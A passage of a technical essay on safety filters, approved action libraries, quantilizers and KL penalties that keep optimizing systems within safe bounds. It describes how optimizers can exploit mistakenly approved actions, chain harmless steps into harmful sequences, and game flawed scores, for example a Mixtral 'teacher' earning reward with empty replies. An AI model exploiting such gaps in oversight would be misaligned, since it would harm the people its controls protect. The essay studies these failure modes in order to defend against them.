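| 0 m/s | 6 m/s | 5 m from the wall | yes |
| 1 m/s | 5 m/s | 4 m from the wall | yes |
| 3 m/s | 3 m/s | 2 m from the wall | no |
| 6 m/s | 0 m/s | has hit the wall | no |

The proposed speed of 6 m/s is in the library, so plain rounding executes it unchanged. People approved that speed, presumably for an open road, but it is unsafe here. Rounding within the safe action set leaves only 0 and 1 m/s as options, so it executes 1 m/s, the nearer of the two.

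The system should check the entries before rounding. If it instead projected the proposal to 2 m/s and then rounded to the nearest entry, 1 and 3 would be equally close, and a tie-breaking rule might pick 3.

The 3 m/s entry also shows that the check can be too cautious. A vehicle that can stop instantly could travel at that speed for one second, stop 2 m from the wall and stay there. The check rejects 3 m/s because that speed reduces the margin faster than *k* allows.

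The derivation assumed that the filter updates the speed continuously, but a library action usually lasts for some time. If the vehicle holds a speed *v* for *T* seconds, the margin at the end should be at least what the continuous condition would have left:

$$h - vT \ge h\,e^{-kT}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v \le \frac{h\,(1 - e^{-kT})}{T}.$$

With one-second steps, the limit at 5 m from the wall falls from 2 to 1.57 m/s, but the 1 m/s entry still passes. Wang and colleagues point out that designers should also consider what happens between steps. A vehicle driving straight at a wall is closest to it at the end of a step, but one that swerves may be closest in the middle.

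After two seconds at 1 m/s, the vehicle is 3 m from the wall and the limit is 0.79 m/s, so only the 0 m/s entry passes. The vehicle stops 2 m short of where it could have gone. Adding a 0.5 m/s entry would bring it 1 m closer.

### A vehicle that cannot stop in time

Real vehicles cannot change speed instantly. If the vehicle is moving at 6 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s², slowing to 2 m/s takes one second and covers 4 m. That uses up the whole margin, and the vehicle is still moving. The filter was correct only for its model, in which speed changes instantly. The model has to include speed in the state, and the action has to be something the vehicle can change instantly, such as how hard it brakes.

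A vehicle moving at speed *v* and braking at *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At 10 m/s with braking of 4 m/s², that is 12.5 m. If it has only 5 m of room, no action in the library is safe, so projection cannot return a safe one. Even with full braking, the vehicle would reach the limit at about 7.7 m/s. The mistake was failing to brake by the last point from which it could have stopped, which was 7.5 m back, or three quarters of a second earlier at 10 m/s. The invariant set excludes such states so that the system has to act while a safe action is still available.

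Ames and colleagues describe a way to build a suitable margin from a known evading manoeuvre, such as braking hard. From each state *s*, imagine carrying out the manoeuvre and record the smallest clearance along the way:

$$h(s) = \inf_{\tau \ge 0}\, \rho(s_\tau),$$

where *s*τ is the state after τ seconds of the manoeuvre and ρ is the clearance in that state, which is negative past the limit. For braking, *h* is the available room minus the stopping distance, here 5 − 12.5 = −7.5. Under mild conditions this gives a valid control barrier function, and the manoeuvre itself always passes the check inside the safe set. A vehicle that starts in the set therefore never runs out of safe actions.

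The resulting set depends on the manoeuvre. A state in which braking would fail but swerving would work counts as unsafe if the designer considered only braking. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the other main method that Wang and colleagues cover, finds the largest possible safe set by assuming the best possible driving. In discrete steps, the margin *V* then satisfies

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\rho(s),\; \max_{a} V(s')\Big\},$$

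where *s*′ is the state that action *a* leads to. The margin is the smaller of the present clearance and the best margin available one step later, and a state is safe if *V* is zero or more.

### The predictive safety filter

Working out a safe set in advance can be difficult. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) instead describes a filter that searches for a safe plan at every step. The plan covers a fixed number of steps, and its first action is as close as possible to the proposal. The plan must stay within all limits and end in a terminal set, a set of states for which engineers already know how to keep the system safe. The filter executes only the first action and then plans again.

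For the vehicle, the terminal set could be standing still. Suppose it is moving at 6 m/s with 12 m of room, and the optimizer proposes to keep that speed for one second. This would leave 6 m, and stopping from 6 m/s takes 4.5 m, so a safe plan exists and the filter executes the proposal. A second later, holding the speed for another second would use up all the room. If the optimizer proposes this, the filter instead chooses the gentlest braking over the next second that would still let full braking stop the vehicle in time, which is about 2.7 m/s².

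If the filter can't find a new full-length plan, it can continue with the rest of its last plan, which still leads to the terminal set. If it keeps failing, it follows the old plan to the end, where the safe controller takes over. This backup plan plays the same role in the proof as the verified next action does in Proposition 1.

Real systems don't follow a model exactly, and errors can build up, so the full version of the filter tightens the limits progressively along the plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger tested it on a simulated pendulum that had to learn to swing upright without going more than 5 degrees past the top. With the settings they chose, the limits tighten by 2% at the first step and by about 38% at the end of a 20-step plan. The terminal set contained states in which the pendulum hung almost still with the motor off. After eight attempts, the pendulum reached the top without breaking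 a limit, whereas the learning program broke the limits when it ran without the filter.

The filter does not depend on how the proposal was produced. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest that it could also correct a student driver. It also does not have to perform the task well. Stopping a vehicle is usually easier than driving it efficiently to its destination, so an unreliable optimizer can be paired with a much simpler filter.

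### Shields built from written rules

Some safety requirements are easier to write as rules than as a distance or margin. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, use a hot water tank as an example. It holds 100 liters and must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 liters per second, and 0 to 1 liter per second flows out at all times.

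The construction starts from a specification, which states the rules in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "at the next step". A program translates the rules into an automaton, a set of states and transitions that tracks whether the tank has followed the rules so far. The engineers describe the water's possible behavior in a second automaton, called an abstraction, which can be much simpler than the real system as long as it allows for everything the real system might do.

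The program then combines the two into a game. The environment chooses how the water level changes, the controller chooses whether to open or close the valve, and the controller loses if it ever breaks a rule. For the tank, the game has 602 states. The program computes the winning region, which is the set of states from which the controller can avoid losing no matter what the environment does. This region is again an invariant set, and the shield permits an action only if every possible result lies inside it.

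The shield uses two thresholds that do not appear in the rules, 93 liters and 4 liters. It prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 liters, because an open valve must stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 liters and bring a tank at 94 to its limit of 100. When the level is low, it keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 liters, because a closed valve could let 3 liters drain away before it may open again.

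A shield can remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses, or correct the agent's choice afterwards. For the second case, Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent rank several actions instead of proposing one. The shield executes the highest-ranked safe action, and picks a safe action of its own only if every ranked action is unsafe. If 6 and 3 m/s are unsafe, a vehicle that ranks the speeds 6, 3, 1, 0 would drive at 1 m/s, as it would with rounding.

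Ranking has an advantage over rounding when distance is misleading. For example, instructions to administer and to withhold a drug can have similar wording but opposite meanings. Rounding picks the entry with the most similar wording, while ranking picks the agent's next choice. But like masking, ranking only works if the agent can compare the library entries.

### What the guarantees assume

All these proofs rely on a model that covers the real system, which Krasowski and colleagues call a conformant model. It can be crude, but it must include everything relevant to safety that the real system might do. A filter that assumes braking of 4 m/s² will let a vehicle approach at 6 m/s with 5 m of room, because the calculated stopping distance is 4.5 m. On a wet road with braking of 2 m/s², the vehicle would need 9 m. If the water pipe delivers 3 liters per second instead of 2, opening the valve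 at 93 liters could make the tank overflow. Alshiekh and colleagues prove nothing about such cases, and their game counts any behavior outside the abstraction as a win for the controller.

Disturbances must also have a known limit. Suppose wind can push the vehicle toward the wall at up to 0.5 m/s. The condition becomes *v* + 0.5 ≤ 0.5*h*, so at 5 m from the wall the highest safe speed drops from 2 to 1.5 m/s. Closer than 2 m, even standing still fails the condition, and none of the four forward speeds moves the vehicle away from the wall, so the library needs an approved reverse speed. If a disturbance has no limit, an absolute guarantee is generally impossible. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore guarantee safety with a chosen probability. This guarantee holds only if the errors stay within their bounds with that probability.

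The barrier condition can correct small errors. If noise pushes the vehicle to 0.6 m from the wall, its margin is −0.4, and the condition requires it to back away at 0.2 m/s or faster. The predictive filter has no such correction. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that minor deviations from the model can make it fail. They add a second planning problem with softer limits, which always has a solution and steers the system back to where the original filter works.

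Krasowski and colleagues found no safety violations in simulated pendulum and quadrotor tasks when any of the three kinds of restriction was active. This was a fair test of the theory, but it doesn't show how often real disturbances stay within the bounded range that the safety check assumed, because the researchers drew the simulated disturbances from that range.

The specification must also be complete. A filter that keeps a vehicle 1 m from a wall does not protect a cyclist on the vehicle's other side, and the rules for the water tank do not cover scalding water. Engineers sometimes leave hazards out on purpose. Krasowski and colleagues note that guarantees for automated driving often cover only "legal" safety, which excludes accidents that other road users make unavoidable.

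### Caution, stalling and large state spaces

Safety filters are usually more cautious than they need to be. When an exact calculation is too hard, engineers enclose all the states an action might lead to in a simpler shape. The shape also contains states the system could never reach, and if any of those is unsafe, the filter rejects the action. Walter and colleagues describe tighter enclosures for complex systems as an active field of research. With barrier functions, the choice of *h* and *k* also matters. Setting *k* to 2 would let the vehicle drive at 6 m/s 5 m from the wall, but following the limit from there would require braking at 12 m/s², three times its maximum.

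Because projection tends to keep a system at the edge of the safe set, small errors in the model also matter more. Krasowski and colleagues report an argument by Fisac and colleagues that an uncertain real system may perform better if the filter replaces an unsafe action with the one that takes the system farthest from danger.

A filter can also stop a system in the wrong place. If a robot always heads straight for its goal and a round pillar is directly in the way, the filter removes all of the robot's motion, because all of it points toward the pillar. The robot then stays safely in front of the pillar forever. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, explain that a filter can create such resting points even when the original controller would always have reached its goal. It can also make a system circle endlessly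 or drift away without limit.

When the safe region has a hole in it, as it does around a pillar, designers can at best reduce the unwanted resting points to one that the system leaves after a slight nudge. Chen and colleagues tuned the controller and the filter together, which in simulations removed resting points that had trapped the system.

Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, used a simulated car to measure how much this can matter. The car could park in any of four places, and a learned policy suggested a route to each. In 50 test runs, a wall blocked the side that the policy initially preferred. With an ordinary filter that stayed as close as possible to the top-rated route, the car never collided with anything, but it never reached a parking place either. In the run shown in the paper, it stopped near the wall.

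A filter that weighed all four routes together reached a parking place in 48 of 50 runs when it planned one second ahead, and in all 50 when it planned two seconds ahead. Another filter also had several routes, but it corrected each one separately and picked the one with the best short-term reward. It never reached a parking place in these runs either. None of the filters caused a collision, but Jun and Joa have no proof that their filter will always find a safe plan.

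The largest obstacle is the number of states. Hamilton–Jacobi methods usually calculate the safe set on a grid. With 100 grid points per variable, four variables need 100 million points and five need 10 billion. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at four variables, though Wang and colleagues model a race car with five. The computation needed to build a shield can also grow exponentially with the number of states in its model, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep only what matters for the rules. Other methods can handle more variables but are often more conservative. For large systems, engineers often train a neural network to estimate the margin, usually without a proof that the estimate is right.

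Some tasks have no usable model. Nobody can list everything that might follow from an action in a real kitchen, let alone put limits on it. Krasowski and colleagues state that safety cannot be proved without such a model.

### What a library of human actions would need

A library can have the same kind of guarantee if approving an entry works like verifying a pair of state and action. Each entry must specify the states in which the system may use it, such as a range of speeds, a minimum amount of room and a dry road. The action must remain safe for its whole duration. It must also end in a state for which the library has another approved entry, whatever disturbance occurs within the assumed limits. Proposition 1 then applies without change.

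The last condition concerns the library as a whole, so nobody can check it by looking at one entry at a time. The formula for the largest safe set shows what to calculate, if the maximum covers only the approved entries *L*(*s*) and the minimum allows for the worst disturbance *w*:

$$V_L(s) = \min\Big\{\rho(s),\; \max_{a \in L(s)}\, \min_{w} V_L(s')\Big\}.$$

Starting from any state in which *V*ʟ is zero or more, the library can keep the system safe. For the vehicle that can change speed instantly, with no wind, a library of 0, 1, 3 and 6 m/s is enough. Without the 0 entry, no state is safe, because every remaining speed eventually takes the vehicle to the wall. A library of thousands of well-chosen manoeuvres could fail in the same way if none lets the vehicle stop.

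Verifying every chain of entries may be too much work. The method of Ames and colleagues suggests an approach that takes less work. Engineers verify one fallback, such as hard braking, and allow any other entry only if the fallback would still work afterwards. Suppose a vehicle that brakes at 4 m/s² is moving at 6 m/s with 12 m of room. Its library has three entries, each lasting one second: speed up by 2 m/s, hold the speed, or brake fully. Speeding up would leave 5 m of room at 8 m/s, and stopping would take 8 m, so that entry fails. Holding the speed passes, because it leaves 6 m and stopping takes 4.5 m, but after that second only braking passes.

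Human approval alone is weak evidence that an action will be safe whenever the system uses it. A recording of a driver safely passing a parked van shows one outcome, on one road surface, with one set of reactions from other people. A guarantee has to cover every state in which the system may repeat the manoeuvre. People can still judge things that the model leaves out, such as whether a manoeuvre would frighten a pedestrian. It therefore makes sense to have people choose the actions in the library and to use a calculation to check which of them are safe in the current state.

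Such a check also weakens the performance guarantee for rounding, because removing unsafe entries can increase the covering radius. At 5 m from the wall, the proposed speed of 6 m/s is itself an entry, but the nearest safe entry differs from it by 5 m/s. A designer who wants useful guarantees of both safety and performance therefore needs enough safe entries in each situation, which a large total number of entries does not ensure.

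## Selection theory: how harm can survive inside an approved library

For dangers that nobody can model, a library's safety depends on the people who approved it, who can make mistakes. The entry nearest to a harmful proposal may keep the harmful part. An optimizer may seek out the few entries that people approved by mistake. Actions that are harmless one at a time may also do damage together.

For example, a program that controls the cooling in a food warehouse might be scored on how much electricity it saves, regardless of the condition of the food.

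### The nearest entry to a harmful proposal

Suppose the program proposes switching off the cooling for eight hours. Its library includes "run the cooling normally", "dim the lights" and "pause the cooling for 30 minutes". The pause is the nearest entry under any sensible distance, so the program chooses it. One pause doesn't harm the food, but it brings the food closer to spoiling than the other two actions would. If the program decides again every 30 minutes and keeps making the same proposal, rounding produces 16 pauses in a row, which keep the cooling off for the full eight hours.

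Rounding over a short distance also removes little harm. Suppose harm changes by at most *K* per unit of distance. If *K* is 1, rounding a proposal with a harm of 0.9 to an entry 0.2 away leaves a harm of at least 0.7.

The best objection to this argument is that such an entry should never have been approved. If every entry is harmless in the current state, it doesn't matter how closely one resembles a bad proposal. The argument applies only where the vetting was imperfect or, as with the pauses, where approval ignored what had happened before. In those cases rounding is worse than a random choice, because it steers harmful proposals towards the wrongly approved entries that resemble them.

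Rounding can also hide signs that something is wrong with the score. A proposal to switch off the cooling for eight hours is one such sign, but a log of executed actions would contain only an approved pause. Designers can preserve these signs by recording each proposal and its distance from the approved action that replaced it.

They can also refuse any proposal that is farther than a threshold *t* from every entry. If no entry has a harm above *h*, every proposal that passes has a harm of at most *h* + *Kt*. This works as an alarm for a misbehaving optimizer, but it doesn't catch a harmful proposal that is close to a mistaken entry.

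The threshold also needs a distance that tracks harm. The opposite drug instructions that Frias compared were only 0.04 apart, so only a threshold below 0.04 would separate them, and a threshold that low would probably also reject many harmless rewordings.

When an action has many settings, refusing proposals that are too far from any approved entry can leave people with most of the work. Suppose there are ten settings, each ranging from 0 to 1, and distance is the largest difference in any one setting. A library of 1,024 evenly spaced entries then has a covering radius of 0.25. A threshold of 0.125 accepts half the range of each setting, and so only (1/2)¹⁰ of all possible proposals, or about one in 1,000. If proposals are spread evenly, people would have to handle almost all of them.

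A fixed fallback, such as running the cooling normally, avoids the delay of asking a person. It also gives the optimizer less control than rounding does, because every rejected proposal leads to the same fallback, whereas rounding lets the optimizer steer the system to any of 4,096 entries by changing its proposal. The fallback must be safe in every state where the system might use it. The optimizer can also still trigger it on purpose, so if the score rewarded shutting the warehouse down, a fallback of shutting it down would not restrict the optimizer.

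*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) analyzes a softer version, in which the system compares every action with a safe baseline and picks the one with the highest *U* − λΔ. Here *U* is the action's score, Δ is a warning signal from overseers and λ is the weight of the warning. Let *B* be the most by which any action can outscore the baseline, and κ the weakest warning that any harmful action receives. If the baseline gets no warning, a harmful action's advantage over it is at most *B* − λκ, so the system never picks a harmful action when λ is above *B*/κ. With *B* = 10 and κ = 0.5, any weight above 20 is enough. But if one harmful action gets no warning, κ is zero and no weight guarantees safety.

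### Selection finds the mistakes

Suppose an approved library contains 4,096 entries and reviewers wrongly approved four of them, or about 0.1%. A program that picked entries at random would do harm about one time in 1,000, but one that always picked the highest-scoring entry could do harm every time.

One of the four entries might be "switch off the cooling in room 7 overnight", which someone approved when the room held tinned food. The room now holds fish. The saving and the harm are linked, because switching off the cooling both saves a lot of electricity and spoils the fish.

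How often selection picks a mistaken entry depends on how much higher those entries tend to score. Suppose the scores of the other entries follow a bell curve, and those of the four mistaken entries follow the same curve shifted upwards.

| Average advantage of the mistaken entries | Chance that one of them scores highest |
|---|---|
| none | 0.1% |
| 1 standard deviation | about 2% |
| 2 standard deviations | about 22% |
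| 3 standard deviations | about 70% |

If the score is unrelated to the mistakes, selection is on average no more dangerous than a random choice. But a program given the same situation every day will make the same choice every day, even if that choice is a mistake.

Rounding offers some protection, because an optimizer that knows nothing about the library reaches a mistaken entry only if that entry happens to be the nearest one to its proposal. This protection weakens if designers train the optimizer with rounding in place, since it can then learn which proposals lead to which entries.

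Rechecking the whole library may still miss a mistake. A second reviewer who notices nine out of ten mistakes has a 0.9⁴, or 66%, chance of finding all four mistakes, and a single remaining one may be enough to cause harm. Checking only the entries the program uses is more efficient, because a program that always picks the highest-scoring entry may use only a few. People would need to check those entries before the program acts, since the fish could spoil on the first night.

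### Quantilizers

Another remedy is to select less aggressively. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution *D*, such as the probabilities with which people would choose each action. It ranks the actions by score and samples at random from the top fraction *q* of this distribution, such as the top 10% when *q* = 0.1.

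Within the top fraction, the quantilizer keeps the relative frequencies of *D* and scales them up by 1/*q*. All other actions get a probability of zero, apart from an adjustment for an action that straddles the cut-off. No action's probability *Q*(*a*) can therefore exceed *D*(*a*)/*q*. For any cost *c*(*a*) that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{q}.$$

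So the expected cost is at most 1/*q* times the expected cost under the base distribution. The designer doesn't need to know what the cost is, so the bound also covers harms nobody has thought of.

Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher expected score. A guarantee that holds for every possible cost must also hold for a cost that falls on a single action, so it limits each action's probability to *D*(*a*)/*q*. The quantilizer maximizes the expected score under this limit by giving each action, from the best down, as much probability as the limit allows until the total reaches 1.

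Suppose the base distribution gives each of the library's 4,096 entries the same probability, and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the worst case, the four mistaken entries have the four highest scores.

| *q* | Entries it samples from | Chance of harm, worst case | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | about 410 | 1% | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | about 41 | 10% | 0.995 |
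| 0.001 | about 4 | 98% | 0.9995 |

Going from *q* = 0.1 to *q* = 0.01 raises the score by less than 5% but makes harm ten times as likely, so most of the risk here comes after selection has already produced most of its benefit.

The base distribution matters as much as *q*. If people would choose one of the four mistaken entries only once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would do so at most once in 10,000 decisions.

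A simple way to approximate a quantilizer is to draw *N* actions from the base distribution and take the best, as a comment in the forum discussion *Explained simply quantilizers* points out. Any given action is at most *N* times as likely as under the base distribution, because it must appear in at least one of the *N* draws. With 100 draws, the worst-case chance of harm is 1 − (1023/1024)¹⁰⁰, or 9.3%, close to the 9.8% for a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01. This method needs a base distribution to draw from, but no special training. Training a model to act as a quantilizer is harder, and a participant in an online discussion hosted by Forethought, a research organization, called it an open problem.

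### When the quantilizer's guarantee helps

The bound assumes that hidden costs are never negative, so the score may overrate an action but never underrate it. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) extended the bound to scores that can underrate actions by a limited amount. Without that limit, only pure imitation has a guarantee, because some ordinary human actions may do great harm while others do great good, and the two may cancel out on average. A quantilizer could keep the harmful actions and drop the good ones that offset them. MIRI also lists this as a weakness.

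Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores, using recorded human play as the base distribution. In one task, a hopping robot earned its score by leaning forward, although the real aim was to stay up and move ahead. In another, a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers did better on the real aim than ordinary optimizers in all three tasks. With the hopping robot, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also did much better than simple imitation, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task with a theoretical guarantee. Carey suggests that errors in learning the distribution from a limited number of recordings may explain such gaps.

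A bound on lost reward is possible if there are many good options and few bad ones. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that can stay in any state, where a few states have a high observed reward but a true reward of zero. It also assumes that good states are common, so that for any threshold δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. The agent picks at random among all states with an observed reward of at least δ.

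Suppose four of 4,096 states are bad and the threshold is 31/32. At least 128 states then qualify, so the chance of picking a bad one is at most 4/128, or 1/32. The expected true reward is at least (31/32)², or about 0.94, so the expected loss is at most about 0.06. This is a good result if a bad state is merely worthless, but a 3% chance of ruining a warehouse full of food would be unacceptable.

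Everitt and colleagues also ran a small experiment on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and four others had a true reward of 0.9 each. An ordinary learning agent spent nearly all its time on the false tile and earned an average true reward of about 0.01 per step. Agents that picked at random among high-reward tiles earned between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. When there was only one good tile, these agents earned between 0.05 and 0.38. Results varied widely between runs, because an agent that picked the false tile stayed there.

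Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare quantilization to picking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple. A random pick is probably fine even if nobody has inspected the apples. But they ask where a trusted base distribution would come from, and how anyone would estimate its expected error or decide how much risk to accept. They also worry that designers will be tempted to lower *q* because doing so seems to improve performance, while risk builds up until the system fails, possibly without warning. The table shows how this could happen. If the program makes ten decisions at each setting, a designer who lowers *q* from 1 to 0.1 and then to 0.01 might well see no harm, even in the worst case.

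Their other objection is that a quantilizer has no special reason to remain one. If it improves itself or builds another agent, it may leave out the random sampling. MIRI's partial answer is that a quantilizer would avoid handing its decisions to an optimizer if doing so were bizarre under the base distribution. A library can go further by containing no action that builds or changes an agent, but if it lets a program write and run code, it might include such actions without anyone noticing.

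### Repeated decisions

The quantilizer's bound gets much weaker over several steps. If it samples separately at each of *T* steps, each step can multiply an action's probability by up to 1/*q*, so a whole sequence can become up to (1/*q*)ᵀ times as likely:

$$Q(a_1, \dots, a_T) \le \frac{D(a_1, \dots, a_T)}{q^T}.$$

With *q* = 0.1 and ten steps, the factor is 10 billion. If people would by chance produce a harmful sequence once in 10 billion attempts, the bound allows the quantilizer to produce one every time. To keep the factor for the whole sequence at 10, *q* would have to be about 0.79 at each step, which is barely different from copying people.

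The factor doesn't multiply if the harms from separate steps add up and no action affects later situations. Each step then does at most 1/*q* times as much harm as under the base distribution, and so does the whole sequence. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to problems where actions do affect later situations. It gives an efficient algorithm but assumes a generalized form of independence between the harms at different steps. That assumption fails for the cooling, where the sixteenth pause is dangerous only because of the fifteen before it.

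A quantilizer can instead rank whole plans and sample from the best fraction *q* of them. The factor is then 1/*q* for the whole plan, however long it is. But the designer needs a base distribution over whole plans, and the program can't easily change its plan partway through without making a new choice that the bound doesn't cover.

### Why approving actions does not approve sequences

A library has the same problem with sequences even without random sampling. If it has 64 entries and the program takes ten steps, there are

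$$64^{10} = 2^{60} \approx 1.15 \times 10^{18}$$

possible sequences. A computer that checked a billion per second would need about 36 years to go through them all. The people who approved the 64 entries have considered almost none of these sequences.

Most sequences may be harmless, but an optimizer that plans ahead can search for the harmful ones if they score well. In the warehouse, it might find that pausing the cooling just after a delivery of warm stock, while the loading door is open, saves a lot of electricity. Each of these actions could seem fine to people considering it alone.

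Single-step approval does cover sequences if the state includes everything that matters and every approved action keeps the system inside a safe invariant set. If approval for a pause depends on the temperature of the food, for instance, the system will reject a later pause once the food is too warm. The argument therefore applies to harm that the state leaves out or that nobody can describe precisely. For example, nobody has a simple measure of how close ten polite messages have come to pressuring a customer.

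People could vet short combinations. With 64 entries there are 4,096 ordered pairs, and vetting them at one minute each would take 68 hours. Vetting the 262,144 sequences of three at the same rate would take more than two years of full-time work. People couldn't vet all the long sequences without some way to rule out many at once.

Another approach is to make each library entry a whole plan. Guo (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization*, turned human demonstrations into macro actions of several steps each. If people approved 4,096 five-step plans, a ten-step run could combine them in only about 17 million ways, compared with 10¹⁸ for single actions. The remaining harm would come from how two plans combine. A fixed plan also can't adapt if something unexpected happens partway through, and its approval then counts for less.

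A third option is to shorten the horizon. A system that stops for human review after every three steps has only 262,144 possible sequences between reviews. But the reviewer has to see what happened before the previous review too, or the program could keep pausing the cooling three times between reviews. Designers can also make the optimizer consider only the next few steps when it scores an action. It then gains nothing by preparing a harmful sequence whose reward comes later, but its individual choices can still add up to one.

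Limits on repetition are easy to enforce and stop the 16 pauses, but they do little against harmful combinations of different actions. If the program may use each of the 64 entries at most once in ten steps, about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ sequences remain, or 48% of the original number.

When people can measure the harm, a limit on the total is better targeted. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes an agent that can fall back on a trusted policy. At each step, the system makes a deliberately high estimate of the harm so far plus the harm from letting the trusted policy finish. The trusted policy takes over permanently before this estimate reaches a limit *d*, so the expected total harm stays below *d*. The limit covers sequences of actions without anyone having to list them. It works only if the estimate is high enough and the trusted policy is safe to switch to.

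### Penalties for departing from human behavior

The soft pull towards human behavior usually relies on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy π and a model β of how people behave:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}.$$

The divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is infinite if the policy ever takes an action that has zero probability under β. A penalty or limit on the divergence is a soft projection.

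Soft projection gives weak protection against rare mistakes. Suppose β picks each of the library's 4,096 entries equally often. A policy that always picks one of the four mistaken entries, at random, has a KL divergence from β of ln 1,024, or only 6.9 nats. With a limit of 1 nat, a policy can still pick a mistaken entry 22% of the time and behave normally otherwise. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.37 is also 1 nat from β, but it can pick a mistaken entry at most 0.27% of the time. The quantilizer limits the ratio π(*a*)/β(*a*) for every action, whereas the KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio and so allows a few very large increases.

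The forum post *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a family of penalties that connects KL divergence and quantilizers. The parameter α sets how much the largest ratios count. As α approaches 1, the penalty becomes the KL divergence, and as α grows without limit, it depends only on the largest ratio, as in a quantilizer.

A penalty of strength λ has a known best response. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, gives the ratio between the probabilities of any two actions:

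$$\frac{\pi^*(a_1)}{\pi^*(a_2)} = \frac{\beta(a_1)}{\beta(a_2)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(a_1) - R(a_2)}{\lambda}\right),$$

where *R* is the score. If people choose two actions equally often, the score alone decides between them, so the penalty can't correct an error in the score. If the four mistaken entries outscore all the others by 7λ, the policy picks one of them about half the time.

### Imitating people the system does not fully know

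Those calculations assumed that β describes people correctly. But as Cohen and colleagues warned, an imitator gives some probability to actions that people never take. A policy can therefore be close to a good imitator without being close to the people it imitates. If it copies the imitator exactly, its divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the people is infinite.

Their theorem about unprecedented events concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could explain the human data and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that predicts human behavior well, a slightly longer one can make the same predictions until some new event, such as the first date in 2031, and then switch to whatever maximizes the score. Both fit all past data equally well, so no amount of past data can reduce the second program's weight relative to the first.

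If the switch takes 100 extra bits to describe, the longer program has 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the shorter one. The divergence depends on the logarithm of that ratio, so a policy that follows the switch has a total divergence of at most 100 bits, or about 69 nats, however long it then runs. Over a million actions, that is less than 0.0001 nats per action. A limit per action that seems strict can therefore allow a complete change of behavior.

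More human data hardly helps. Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly over time than any computable function that goes to infinity. So new events that are simple to describe keep occurring, and each is an opportunity to switch.

They also considered limiting the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. This is worse than limiting the KL divergence. Even with a perfect model of people, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the score, which are the ones to worry about when the score is flawed. A limit on the KL divergence at least rules out any action that the model of people gives zero probability.

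The theorem concerns an imitator that nobody can build, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in the language model Mixtral. They trained one copy to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student, played by the unmodified model. The teacher's reward was higher when a separate program rated the student's replies as more positive. The teacher could depart from the unmodified model by at most 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

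With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then often gave empty replies too, which the program rated as neutral and rewarded with half the maximum. The teacher used much of its allowance on the first few empty replies. After those, another empty reply was the likely continuation even for the unmodified model, so continuing used almost no more of the allowance. With 10 nats, the teacher switched to empty replies only part of the time. In longer conversations, empty replies were at least as frequent, although the allowance per word was smaller.

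GPT-3.5, another language model, compared pairs of conversations and chose the unmodified teacher over the 10-nat version in 85% of cases and over the 20-nat version in 89%. A divergence of 10 nats can make something that happens once in 22,000 conversations happen every time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so the policy had probably diverged more from real teachers than from the model of them.

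The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can easily switch an imitator to simple behavior unlike a person's. It does not show that the simplest switches are the ones that score near the maximum, which the theorem also requires. The harm was trivial, and both models are now old. Newer models predict people better, but the theorem gives little reason to expect better prediction alone to remove the problem.

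Imitators can also be too certain. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained neural networks to imitate experts on simulated robot tasks. The networks' predicted uncertainty about what an expert would do fell almost to zero in situations far from the demonstrations, where it should have risen. The KL penalty then became enormous and pulled the robot towards poor guesses, making training slow and unstable. They fixed this with a statistical method whose predicted uncertainty stays high away from its data. The higher uncertainty helps performance, but it also permits more unusual actions in new situations, which is the weakness Cohen and colleagues describe.

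### A cautious imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks a person for help when it isn't sure. It keeps a set of plausible models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. The probabilities of all the actions may then add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder as its probability of asking for help.

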